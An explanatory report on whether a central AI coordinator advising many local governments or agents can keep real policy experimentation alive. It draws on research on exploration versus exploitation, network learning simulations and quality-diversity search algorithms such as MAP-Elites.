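# Can central AI coordination preserve genuine experimentation among subunits?

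## What would count as genuine experimentation under a central coordinator?

Many large organizations give their units some freedom in how they work. Federal countries leave much of schooling and policing to states or provinces, and companies leave sales methods to branches. Software that directs many AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) may give each agent some choice of method. A central body can compare what the units do and pass on what works. But the comparison is informative only while the units do different things, and passing on what works makes them more alike.

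Suppose fifty local governments want to reduce homelessness and all take advice from one AI system. Each government sends the system its rules, spending and results, and can ask what to try next. The AI system is a coordinator, meaning a central body, human or AI, that can set rules for, fund or inform many units. Each local government is a subunit, which acts under the coordinator with some discretion. A subunit's local policy is the rule or way of acting it follows. (In machine learning, "policy" also means an agent's rule for choosing actions.) Homogenization is the loss of substantive differences among the units' policies.

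The parts of this arrangement already exist. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists four uses of language models in policymaking: collecting material, comparing it, finding patterns across it and drafting text, with drafting perhaps the strongest at present. *Mapping and Comparing Climate Equity Policy Practices Using RAG LLM-Based Semantic Analysis* (2026) describes a system that resembles the fifty-government case on a smaller scale. It finds cities with similar climate plans and shows planners which actions a peer's plan includes that theirs does not. The study also found that plans from the same region are often similar, so some convergence can occur without a shared adviser.

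The case for pooling results is strong because a small town sees too few homeless families in a year to tell whether a rent subsidy worked, while fifty towns together may see enough. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose quality they could only estimate with error. Firms that averaged their separate estimates into one shared score hired best. Firms that each relied on their own estimate came close behind, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. Pooling worked best because it combined many independent estimates, and a coordinator that leads every town to judge in the same way loses that independence.

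Legal scholars have proposed a similar arrangement for the American states, with the federal government as a clearing house for information about state policies. Gewirtzman (2015), in *Complex Experimental Federalism*, warned that this would tilt states towards existing solutions. They might all settle early on a mediocre one, and more of them would free-ride by waiting for others to experiment and then copying the results. He added that the effect might be incomplete, because states attend mostly to states like themselves and may ignore a clearing house they distrust.

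### Exploration and exploitation

March (1991) described the pull towards sameness in general terms in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. The paper distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organization already knows. A city is exploiting when it expands the shelter program with the best record, and exploring when it tries a program nobody has run. An organization that only explores spends resources on trials without getting much benefit from them, and one that only exploits can get stuck with a second-rate method. March worried that experience favors exploitation, because its returns come sooner, more surely and closer to the people who made the decision.

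Computer scientists study the same trade-off with the "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, where the player sees only the result of the arm just pulled. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, recall a classic failure. Suppose people try two policies once each, and the better one fails while the worse one succeeds. Anyone who picks the policy with the higher average so far will now choose the worse one. That policy's average can never fall to zero, the better policy's average, because its first try succeeded, so nobody tries the better policy again. If the better policy works 60% of the time and the worse one 50%, the chance of this start is 0.4 × 0.5, or one in five.

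Banihashem and colleagues proved that, in their model, users who make several decisions each still do not explore enough for their own sake. For any fixed number of decisions per user, there is some chance that the group permanently abandons the better option. The expected loss, measured against always making the best choice, therefore grows in proportion to the number of users. The proof assumes that everyone sees the whole record, which is what the shared adviser would provide. Banihashem and colleagues conclude that the push to explore has to come from outside.

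Hedden and Raghavan directly tested whether sharing the record hinders learning. In their simulation, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options, always taking the one that looked better. In one version everybody saw all earlier results; in the other, people belonged to separate groups and saw only their own group's. The researchers then pooled all the results and checked whether they pointed to the better option. They failed to do so more often when everyone shared a single record, and failures became rarer as the number of groups rose, because separate groups do not all have the same bad luck at the start. However, the simulation measured only what society finds out, not how well people fare in the meantime.

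A centre could still explore. Hedden and Raghavan note that a single algorithm can explore plenty if it gives a bonus to options with little data. They doubt that a commercial platform would use such an algorithm, since no customer wants to buy a car that is probably worse for the benefit of later customers. They also say that in practice there is no social planner to choose the right algorithm. A coordinator over fifty governments comes much closer to being that planner, but it would still face fifty mayors who each want the policy that looks best now.

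March's own simulation closely matches the case of the fifty governments. In it, fifty people and an "organizational code" (the organization's official beliefs) hold beliefs about 30 facts. People gradually adopt the code's beliefs, and the code adopts the majority view among those who know more than it does. Everyone ends up with the same beliefs, some of them false. Final knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from people and people learned slowly from the code, because the code can improve only by learning from people who still disagree with it. This suggests that the adviser should be quick to learn from the governments' results, and the governments should be slow to take its advice. But nobody in the model checks a belief against reality, so it shows how differences in belief disappear but not how new trials might restore them.

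### Three kinds of coordinator

The most familiar central coordinator is a national government overseeing its regions. It can override local law, attach conditions to funding and publish comparisons. Its control is partial because regional officials answer to their own voters. Gewirtzman notes that American states keep a good deal of discretion even under clear federal mandates. Parties and interest groups also carry policies from state to state without federal approval.

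A system that directs AI agents can experiment more freely. A lead program can split a task, give each agent a different method, rerun the task from the same starting point and discard the failures, all at little expense and without harming residents when a trial goes badly. But the agents may all be copies of one model, and different instructions may then lead to much the same work.

The third kind is a possible future world authority that relies on AI to gather information and to advise or direct governments everywhere. It would have as much reach over people's lives as a government and could spread a template as fast as software does. Because no country would be outside it, nobody could compare its results with those of a rival system, and hopes for a long future with many ways of life would depend on what it allowed. There is no direct evidence about such a body. The indirect evidence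 comes from governments, where politics limits the centre, and from AI agents, where politics mostly does not, so neither source fully applies to a world authority.

### Three tests

In the rest of this report, experimentation is genuine when units try substantively different policies, somebody measures the results well enough to attribute them to those policies, and the results can change what units do. An arrangement can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

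Fifty state laws written from one template would fail the test of substantive difference, and the American states have come close to this on some subjects. USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity (2019) compared nearly a million bills with known model legislation, the ready-made bills that lobby groups and think tanks write for lawmakers. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these models over eight years, and more than 2,100 of them became law. A "Right to Try" bill, on access to unapproved drugs for the terminally ill, passed in 41 states. As more states adopt the same law, fewer are left to compare them with, but a comparison is still possible when adoption is limited. For example, a model bill on asbestos lawsuits became law in 12 states, which leaves 38 for comparison.

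That investigation matched wording, which is a poor guide to whether policies differ once AI writes the drafts. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* lists rewriting the same content in different registers for different audiences as one of the models' strengths. An adviser could therefore give fifty governments fifty texts that share hardly a sentence but set out the same policy. The test has to compare what each law requires, of whom, and with what funding.

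If fifty governments pass different laws and collect no outcome data, nobody can say what each law achieved. Collecting data afterwards may not help much, because if every law exists in only one place, nobody can tell whether a good result came from the law or the place. Gardner (1996), in *The "States-as-Laboratories" Metaphor in State Constitutional Law*, lists what a scientific experiment needs: a testable hypothesis, a systematic program of trials, control groups and randomization. Gewirtzman observes that governments with different aims also tend to collect different figures, so more variety can make the evidence less comparable. Fifty governments would probably learn more by trying five policies, with ten governments to each and one agreed measure of homelessness, than by each trying a different policy.

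A good trial whose results nobody uses passes both of those tests but fails the last. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioral scientists. Most of the trials tested new or reworded letters and emails, such as reminders to pay a bill on time. City staff had helped design the trials, and the changes were cheap, but the cities adopted only 27% of them. They adopted 30% of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those whose estimated effect was negative. Cities were much more likely to adopt a change if they had already been sending a similar message before the trial. They adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing messages, but only 6 of 52 messages created for the trial.

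DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every change that worked. They attribute most of the gap to organizational inertia, since someone has to keep sending a new letter. The third test is whether the evidence affects the decision, and in these trials it had very little effect. A city can pass this test without copying every success, because it may have good reasons to decline. A coordinator might do better than scattered cities at putting evidence to use. DellaVigna and colleagues cite an experiment in which Brazilian mayors who heard about a successful taxpayer reminder letter became more likely to use one.

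### Two reasons for wanting variety

People often defend local differences for reasons other than experimentation. Gewirtzman separates two older arguments from the experimental one. On the localist view, a state government knows its own communities, so it can fit policy to them better than a national government can. On the pluralist view, groups that could never win a national majority can still live somewhere under rules they favor. Both arguments hold even if no one learns anything from the differences.

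Learning which policies work and respecting differences between towns can require opposite designs. To learn, a coordinator would pick similar towns, assign policies at random, hold them fixed for some years and then drop the ones that did badly. But random assignment may give a town a homelessness policy that its residents voted against. To respect differences, the coordinator would let each town choose its policy and set no end date. The results would then be hard to compare, because the towns that choose a policy are likely to differ from the towns that refuse it.

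Gardner argues that if life in Texas really is fundamentally different from life in California, it is hard to see how either state can learn much from the other. The case for experimenting to produce shared lessons therefore weakens as the case for fitting policy to local conditions gets stronger. A coordinator can reduce this tension by studying which policy suits which kind of place, but it then needs several places of each kind under each policy, and fifty governments allow few such comparisons.

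### The laboratory idea and three answers

The experimental argument usually starts from Justice Brandeis's 1932 dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. The US Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that forbade anyone to make and sell ice without a license. Brandeis would have upheld it, arguing that one "courageous State" can "serve as a laboratory" when its people wish it, "without risk to the rest of the country". James Bryce had written much the same about American federalism in 1888. Later readers have often taken the passage as an argument for states over the centre. Gardner reads it more narrowly, as a plea to let government try a reasonable remedy in the Depression. The text supports this reading, since Brandeis wanted the power to experiment to rest in "the States and the Nation".

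The laboratory idea leaves open what a centre should do. One view is that a centre can cultivate variety by assigning different policies, protecting them long enough to measure them, and compensating units for risks they would not take alone. The bandit results give this view some theoretical support, since they call for exploration driven from outside. Another view is that a centre tends to destroy variety whatever its intentions, because shared information, shared templates and the wish to use the best policy known so far everywhere all make units more alike. The two views are compatible up to a point, since a centre may be able to keep its units different but have strong incentives not to.

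The remaining answer is that decentralized variety teaches so little that little would be lost without it. Gardner's doubts about the laboratory metaphor lend some support to this view. If states left to themselves seldom measure their policies or act on what they find, a coordinator would not have to do much to produce more learning than they do. This would not affect the localist and pluralist arguments.

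## When does variety among subunits pay?

When subunits use different policies, at any moment some of them are using one with a poorer record than the best available. Whether the coordinator gains anything in return depends largely on the kind of problem. Researchers picture a problem as a landscape in which each policy is a location and the height of the ground there is how well the policy works. A smooth landscape has one hill, so any unit that keeps making small improvements reaches the top. A rugged landscape has many hills, and a unit that accepts only improvements will stop at the top of the one it started on, which may be low.

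Landscapes become rugged when the effect of one decision depends on another. Suppose a city houses homeless people in shelters, runs its support services from a central office, and scores 6 on some agreed measure. If it moves people into flats but keeps the services in the central office, many tenants lose touch with the services and the score falls to 4. If it keeps the shelters and sends support workers out to them, it spends more for little benefit and scores 5. Doing both scores 9. A city that tries one change at a time and keeps only what helps will stay at 6, and so will fifty cities that start from the same place. A city that had started with flats would have reached 9 just by sending support workers out to tenants.

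Many simulations use a formal version of this idea called the NK landscape. A policy consists of N yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each depends on its own setting and the settings of K others. The policy's score is the average of those values. When K is zero, a unit can settle each decision separately and there is only one peak, but the number of peaks grows as K rises.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews decades of research on groups searching such landscapes. Closely connected groups tend to do best on smooth problems, where good solutions spread quickly, and loosely connected groups tend to do better on rugged ones, where they keep more solutions under consideration. The hardest case is a lone peak in flat ground, where units can't learn from one another's results where to look. That may help explain a result from *Decentralization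 and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000), which modeled federated organizations whose subunits search in parallel and combine what they find. The benefits of this arrangement first rose and then fell as the problem became harder.

### How learning uses up differences

In March's simulation, members who quickly adopt the organization's code give up some of their own correct beliefs before those beliefs can enter the code. March also mixed fast learners, who had a 90% chance each period of adopting the code's position on a disputed point, with slow learners, who had a 10% chance. Mixed groups ended up knowing more than uniform groups with the same average learning speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit until everyone's beliefs converged. March points out that no individual has an obvious reason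 to learn slowly while others learn fast, so a group that leaves the choice to its members may have too few slow learners.

Newcomers can also restore variety. When members learned quickly, replacing a moderate number of them with uninformed recruits improved the code. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to duplicate what the code already contained. Turnover mattered even more when the facts could change. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each period, an organization with fixed membership learned for a while and then declined until its beliefs were no better than chance. With 10% turnover per period, it kept a moderate level of knowledge.

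### An example with ten units

March's model has no payoffs, so we cannot use it to determine when variety is worthwhile. Suppose ten units choose between two policies. Policy A yields 6 points per unit in the first round and 7 in every later round. Policy B yields 4 in the first round, 5 in the second and 9 from the third onward, perhaps because it works well only once several other changes are in place. The table compares keeping all ten units on A with putting three on B for three rounds and then moving all ten to the better policy.

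| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten on A | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 270 |
| Three on B, and B improves | 54 | 64 | 76 | 90 | 284 |
| Three on B, and B stays at 4 | 54 | 61 | 61 | 70 | 246 |

If B improves, the group loses 12 points from variety over the first two rounds, then gains 6 in the third and 20 in each later round. It is ahead by the end of round four. A coordinator that compared the two policies after round two would see B scoring 5 against the other policy's 7, and would probably close B down.

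If B never improves, the trial loses 24 points. Nobody knows in advance whether B will improve, so the decision depends on the odds and on how long the coordinator can wait. Over ten rounds, a successful trial gains 134 points, so it is worth running if B has more than about a 15% chance of improving. Over four rounds, the gain is only 14 points, and the chance has to exceed 63%. Over three rounds, the trial loses points even if B improves.

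Moving all ten units to B at the start would earn 40, 50, 90 and 90 points, which over four rounds is no better than never trying B. If B failed, this would lose 80 points, compared with 24 under the mixed arrangement. The mixed arrangement does better because seven units avoid B's poor early rounds.

However, this assumes that the seven can copy B in its finished form. If they also have to go through the 4 and the 5, the group does not get ahead until round seven. The example also leaves out luck, so one unit on B would teach the others as much as three while giving up a third as many points. A real coordinator needs several because one city's good result may have more to do with the city than with the policy. The pioneers also do worse than the rest, as March's slow learners did. By the end of round four, each pioneer has earned 27 points and each of the others 29.

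### How widely should units share results?

In the example, everyone learns about B at the right moment. For some years researchers disagreed about whether units should see one another's results quickly or slowly. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated agents that searched a rugged landscape and copied their most successful contacts. Agents that each saw only a few neighbors did better in the long run than agents that all saw one another.

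Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested the idea on people and found the opposite. They ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Players searched a hidden map for the highest payoff over 15 rounds, and after each round they saw where their three contacts had searched and what those contacts had earned. Groups earned more in networks where information could reach everyone in fewer steps, even on complex maps. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), who reran the game with language-model agents in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, report that Mason and Watts attributed the difference to imperfect copying. People copied their neighbors only partly and with errors, which preserved enough variety for fast communication to help.

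Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, produced both results in one simulation by changing the copying rule. Each of their 100 agents looked at a small sample of its contacts and considered either the best performer's solution or the most common one, depending on the rule. The agent adopted that solution only if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Sparse networks did better when agents followed the best performer, as Lazer and Friedman's agents had, while dense networks did better when agents followed the majority. Barkoczi and Galesic do not know exactly what rule Mason and Watts's players used, but those players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared, which looks like following the majority.

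The two results fit together because the network and the copying rule both affect how fast a group converges. Following the best performer spreads one solution quickly, so the group needs a slow network to preserve alternatives. Following the majority is slower, since a new solution starts out rare, so a dense network helps good solutions spread. Groups tended to do badly when the rule and the network both sped up convergence or both slowed it. A coordinator that publishes a league table and urges every town to copy the winner combines a dense network with the fastest copying rule, which works poorly on rugged problems.

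What units share also matters. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated agents with different skills who could either copy a contact's solution or ask the contact how to improve their own. On a rugged landscape, copying alone raised the group's average, but the best solution the group found was worse than when the same agents worked alone. Copying worked better in sparse networks and asking in dense ones. Groups could get the benefits of both by asking first and copying later. For the fifty governments, that would mean first circulating advice about one another's plans and holding back the recommendation to switch until later.

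Groups sometimes find better solutions when information spreads slowly among their members. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports a data science competition in which the groups with slower networks found better solutions in every trial. Centralized networks can also avoid herding. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* describes experiments in which more centralized groups gained from learning from one another while members at the edge stayed relatively independent. The benefit appeared when information flowed both ways along each link, but not when it flowed one way between a core and a periphery. If that carries over to governments, a coordinator that also receives information from its units may reduce variety less than one that only sends information to them.

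Hong and Page (2004) showed in a simulation that a group of solvers with different methods can beat a group of the individually best solvers, because the best solvers tend to get stuck in the same places. Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem published with the simulation contains little beyond its assumptions. Grim and colleagues (2019) varied the randomness of the problem landscape and found that the diverse group's advantage depended on it. Hemmatian and colleagues add that too much difference between members creates friction instead of new solutions. Hong and Page's result therefore gives a coordinator some reason to want differences in approach, but it doesn't show that a mixed group will beat an expert one on a particular problem.

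### A shared catalogue of good practice

*Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) models something closer to a coordinator's clearing house. It simulates 100 firms over 400 rounds, with each firm defined by 48 interdependent yes-or-no decisions. A firm tries changing one decision at a time and keeps the change if it helps. It may learn from others only when no single change helps.

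Firms in the simulation can learn in several ways. In one, a firm looks at ten fixed neighbors and copies part of what the best performer does. In another, it uses a public catalogue of partial practices. To build the catalogue, the program takes up to ten of the best firms that differ from one another and lists the combinations of decisions that two or more of them share. A firm calculates how well each of up to ten entries would perform alongside its other decisions, then adopts the best one.

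Almirall and Tucci measured diversity as the share of firms with a set of decisions that no other firm had. Over the second 200 rounds, copying the best neighbor reduced that share by 14.0 percentage points, while choosing from the catalogue reduced it by 6.0. At round 200 the researchers detected no difference in how good the two methods' solutions were, but by round 400 choosing from the catalogue had produced better ones.

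The two methods compared differ in where practices come from, how they are bundled and whether firms judge them for themselves. The comparison therefore cannot show that a shared catalogue protects variety, since the firms' own judgment may account for much of the difference. The firms can also work out how a practice will perform for them before they adopt it, whereas a town would have to run a trial to find out.

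Judging between catalogue entries helped little when the firms were alike. Comparing ten entries instead of seeing one raised the score of the best solution by 0.0091 in the most diverse industries and by 0.0004 in the most uniform ones, where scores were a little above 0.7. Starting with nearly identical firms lowered the best score by 0.0268, about thirteen times the loss from building the catalogue from ten random firms instead of the ten best. The catalogue can list only what leading firms are still doing, a limit that quality-diversity algorithms avoid by storing good solutions of many kinds.

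Almirall and Tucci also tested a mandate that required firms to adopt the catalogue's most widely shared practice whether or not it suited them. When the mandate covered every adoption, the best score was 0.0099 lower than under free choice. Firms also became less alike. Two firms differed on an average of 22.6 of their 48 decisions, up from 18.1 under free choice, because the common practice fitted each firm badly in a different way and each made different changes to compensate. A coordinator that only counted differences would have concluded that the mandate was good for variety.

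The researchers then disrupted the industries at round 200 by redrawing the payoffs, so that practices that had worked might stop working. A complete redraw raised the best final score in the most uniform industries from 0.7108 to 0.7160 and lowered it in the most diverse ones from 0.7402 to 0.7317. The uniform firms had run out of small improvements, and the disruption gave them new ones. The diverse firms lost a catalogue that was still useful, but their industries still scored higher after the disruption than the uniform industries did without it.

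The benefit to uniform industries was less reliable than the advantage of diversity. When the researchers tightly limited how many decisions a firm could change, the benefit disappeared at two of the five levels of interdependence. The average performance of uniform firms also fell under that limit, even though their best solution improved overall. March's organization with fixed membership never recovers from change because its members learn only from one another, whereas these firms keep testing small changes against results. A uniform set of governments might therefore cope with change if each kept experimenting on a small scale.

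Popularity was a poor guide after the disruption. Immediately after a complete redraw, 93.4% of the catalogue's practices were still common enough among leading firms to stay on the list. But at that point, comparing ten of them was no better than seeing only one. A coordinator that judges a policy by how many cities use it could keep recommending it after it has stopped working.

These results come from a model in which firms do not compete, go out of business or answer to voters, and the sizes of the effects depend on the settings the researchers chose. The largest gap between uniform and diverse industries was about 4% of the score. The results are better evidence about how learning can reduce variety than about how much variety a real coordinator should keep.

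### When uniformity is better

On a smooth problem, variety mostly delays the answer. In Barkoczi and Galesic's landscape with one peak, every kind of agent eventually reached the peak, and those that copied the best performer got there fastest. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (2020) similarly reports that solvers who each built on the previous person's work did better on smooth problems, while independent solvers did better on rugged ones if the group then picked the best solution. To improve the wording of a payment reminder, a coordinator can probably send everyone the best version and refine it from there.

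A coordinator will often not know whether the landscape is smooth or rugged, but it can look for evidence in similar units that start from different policies and make small improvements without copying one another. If the units end up with much the same policy, the landscape is probably smooth. If they get stuck on different policies with different results, it is probably rugged, and the weaker units may gain more from a large change than from another small one.

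Variety also does poorly over a short horizon. In Barkoczi and Galesic's rugged landscape, copying the best performer gave the highest payoffs early on but fell behind later. A mayor with a year left in office, or a city facing a shelter crisis this winter, may reasonably adopt the best policy known today. In the ten-unit example, a coordinator optimizing only for the first three rounds should never try B.

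The case for variety is also weaker when failures do serious harm. March shows that wider variation in results helps an organization trying to finish first among many, but hurts one trying to avoid finishing last. A coordinator can seek variation when it can discard the bad results with little harm and copy the good ones. If a failed trial means a collapsed bridge or a winter without shelter, the worst result may matter more than the best.

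When a trial goes ahead and failure could do serious harm, there is reason to spread warnings widely. Li, Rahimian and Fang (2025), in *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity*, simulated a group searching for scattered resources. The group collected most when members shared discoveries over a moderate distance, because sharing them too widely drew everyone to the same place. When the researchers added hazards and raised the penalty for hitting one, the best sharing distance increased. A coordinator might want to report dangerous failures to every unit at once but be slower to recommend successes. The model did not test this arrangement, because one setting controlled how far both kinds of message spread.

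Some policies are valuable mainly because everyone uses the same one. Ambulance crews from neighboring towns need radios that work together, and fifty governments need a common definition of homelessness to compare their results. Suppose that in the ten-unit example every unit earned an extra 3 points in each round in which all ten used the same policy. The mixed trial would then lose the group 96 points over the first three rounds, and the group would not get ahead until round eight, even if B succeeded. If the units could never all use the same policy, they would give up that bonus in every round.

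## How do quality-diversity algorithms keep variety under central control?

A coordinator that compares policies and keeps only the best one loses some variety with every comparison. Computer scientists ran into the same problem with search programs, which might try thousands of robot designs and end up with many near-copies of one. Quality-diversity algorithms instead look for many good solutions of different kinds. A single program usually holds all the records and chooses every trial, but variety lasts because the program limits which solutions it compares with one another.

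### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms grew out of evolutionary algorithms, which keep a set of solutions, make altered copies of them, score the copies and keep the highest scorers. This works badly when higher scores lead away from the goal. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) gives the example of a maze in which a robot that always tries to get closer to the exit ends up in a dead end. Novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores the score. It measures how far each solution's behavior is from the most similar behaviors on record, and favors the solutions that are farthest away. In the maze, it favors robots that finish somewhere new, even if that is farther from the exit.

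Novelty alone also turns up many useless solutions. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) added a test of quality that compares each solution only with similar ones. Lehman and Stanley were evolving virtual creatures, which tend to converge on a single body shape because ordinary selection favors whichever shape is easiest to exploit. They compared each creature's speed only with that of creatures of similar height, mass and number of joints. Cully and Demiris report that the final population contained 1,000 species, from slow, heavy four-legged creatures to light one-legged hoppers.

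Mouret and Clune (2015) simplified the idea in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, which introduced the MAP-Elites algorithm. Under local competition, a creature's rivals are its nearest neighbors, which change as the search goes on. MAP-Elites instead fixes the kinds of solution in advance and keeps the best solution of each kind. It has become the most popular quality-diversity algorithm. Qin, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization*, counted 716 publications in the field between 2015 and 2024.

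### How MAP-Elites works

The user chooses a score and a few descriptors, which are measured features that decide which kind a solution belongs to. The user then divides each descriptor into ranges, and the combinations of ranges form a grid of cells. An archive stores the best solution found so far in each cell. The program fills some cells with random solutions and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored solution at random, with an equal chance for each.
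2. Make an altered copy of it.
3. Score the copy and measure its descriptors, to find out which cell it belongs in.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if it beats the score of the solution there. Otherwise discard it.

No value of a descriptor counts as better than another. Mouret and Clune use soft robots to explain why this matters. Evolved designs rarely used a stiff, bone-like material. A bonus for using bone might have produced robots with too much of it, and nobody knew how large the bonus should be. If the amount of bone is a descriptor, the program looks for the best robot at every level of bone use.

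Suppose a coordinator describes homelessness policies by their cost and by how strict they are, meaning how many conditions tenants must meet. The score is the share of clients who still have a home after a year. The archive holds six policies:

| | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 0.60 | empty |
| Strict | 0.35 | empty | empty |

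The program picks the 0.70 policy and cuts its spending, which produces a cheap, lenient policy that scores 0.55. This policy replaces the one that scored 0.50 in its cell, even though a policy elsewhere in the grid scores 0.90. A search that kept only the best policy would have discarded the new policy.

Researchers usually report two measures of an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a solution, and the replacement leaves it at six out of nine, or 67%. The QD-score is the sum of the stored scores, and the replacement raises it from 3.45 to 3.50. Suppose the next newcomer is a strict policy of medium cost that scores 0.30. It scores lower than everything in the archive, but its cell is empty, so the program stores it. Coverage rises to 78% and the QD-score to 3.80.

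An ordinary evolutionary algorithm with room for six policies would replace its weakest policy, which scores 0.35, with the one scoring 0.55, and reject the one scoring 0.30. It would then hold two cheap, lenient policies and no strict ones. Its policies would score higher on average than the archive's (0.61 against 0.54), but they would cover only five of the nine cells, with a QD-score of 3.15.

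The QD-score is a flawed target because filling an empty cell with a poor policy added 0.30 to it, six times as much as improving a fairly good one. Full coverage may also be impossible. Mouret and Clune note that physical laws may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight. Similarly, there may be no cheap strict policy, because checking on tenants costs money.

### How weaker solutions lead to better ones

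The city in the earlier example was stuck at a score of 6 with shelters. Moving people into flats scores only 4, but if the type of housing is a descriptor, the archive keeps this policy as the best of its kind. A later trial can add visiting support workers and reach 9. Researchers call a weaker solution that leads to a better one a stepping stone.

This depends on the descriptors. If cost were the only one, and flats cost the same as shelters, the design scoring 6 would keep the one scoring 4 out of the archive. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith, 2026) lists this among the limits of MAP-Elites, since keeping only the top scorer in each cell can throw away a solution that would have led to a new kind of solution.

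Mouret and Clune looked for stepping stones by tracing ancestry. They evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", using connection cost and modularity as descriptors. Most stored networks had a parent in a nearby cell, but many of the best had a more distant parent. The full ancestries of four randomly chosen networks passed through many regions of the grid. Across 20 runs, MAP-Elites also found better top performers than an algorithm that selected for performance alone. Mouret and Clune called these experiments preliminary.

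Later work proved that limiting competition to cells can by itself improve the solutions an algorithm finds. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares two algorithms that store the same number of solutions and alter them in the same way. In MAP-Elites, a new solution competes only with the one in its cell, while in the other algorithm it competes with the whole population. One of the problems studied resembles choosing a limited number of clinic sites to reach as many people as possible. With the number of sites as the descriptor, MAP-Elites reaches at least 63% of the best possible result in an expected time that grows as a power of the problem's size. On some instances, the other algorithm needs exponential time to reach about half. MAP-Elites keeps the best plan of each size, so it can build a good plan with three sites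 from a good plan with two. The proof concerns specially constructed worst cases, so it doesn't show how often the advantage appears in practice.

*Theoretical Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms with Quality Diversity* (Dang, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the solution for one pair can be part of the solution for another. Each pair has its own cell, so a route from A to B never competes with a route from C to D. But adding a road to the end of a stored route can produce the best route for another pair, and joining A–B to B–C can produce the best route from A to C.

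The 2024 preprint of this analysis, *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem*, gives the number of trials the search needs on a network of *n* points. Altering one route at a time takes on the order of *n*⁴ trials on the hardest networks. Also joining randomly chosen pairs of routes lowers this to at most about *n*³·⁵√(log *n*), and joining only routes that meet lowers it to about *n*³ log *n*. For 100 points, leaving out constant factors, this is roughly 100 million, 21 million and 5 million trials. Dang and colleagues wanted to explain why the method works and did not try to beat standard route-finding software.

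The cells in this problem don't compete with each other but share material freely, which makes the search faster. Sharing works well here because any part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, but few problems divide so neatly. Hutchinson and colleagues tried a similar recombination on simulated walking robots, copying whole blocks of settings from two stored solutions. The QD-score rose by 4.6% on one task and 11.3% on another, with no clear gain on a third.

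Weak solutions can serve as stepping stones only if the program keeps experimenting with them. In MAP-Elites, a solution scoring 0.30 has the same chance of producing the next trial as one scoring 0.90. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, tested the effect of giving high scorers more of the trials. They used a relative of MAP-Elites that has no cells and keeps a solution only if it is far from every other solution that scores as well or better. Making the top scorer about 7 times as likely to be chosen as the bottom one made almost no difference. At about 22,000 times as likely, the QD-score fell by 44% with a smaller archive and 64% with a larger one. Coverage dropped from nearly 100% to 52%, but the best score hardly changed, so a coordinator that watched only its best policy would not have noticed the loss.

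### A stock of alternatives

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), an early success in robotics, used the archive as a reserve of ways for a six-legged robot to walk. The descriptors were the share of time each leg spent on the ground, divided into five levels for each leg, which gives 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the archive held about 13,000 gaits.

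The researchers then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg. A standard hand-designed gait slowed from 0.24 meters per second to about 0.04. The robot tried a promising gait from the archive, compared the result with the simulation's prediction, and revised its predictions for similar gaits before choosing the next one. It typically found a gait that worked in about a minute and eight trials, with typical speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 meters per second depending on the damage. Many gaits that had been mediocre on six good legs were now useful, and a catalogue of current leaders' practices, like Almirall and Tucci's, would have left them out.

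### Islands

Dividing the population also protects variety. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and exchange solutions only occasionally, so an early success on one island cannot take over the others before they have developed their own solutions. This separation delays a solution's contact with better solutions of any kind, whereas a cell protects it only from better solutions of other kinds.

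Programs that search with language models often combine MAP-Elites grids with islands. *GAE* (2026) describes OpenEvolve, a system for evolving computer code. It shows a language model a stored program along with some of the best ones found so far, and asks for an improved version. OpenEvolve sorts the results into a MAP-Elites grid and splits the archive into islands. A central controller runs the islands in parallel, and programs occasionally migrate between them.

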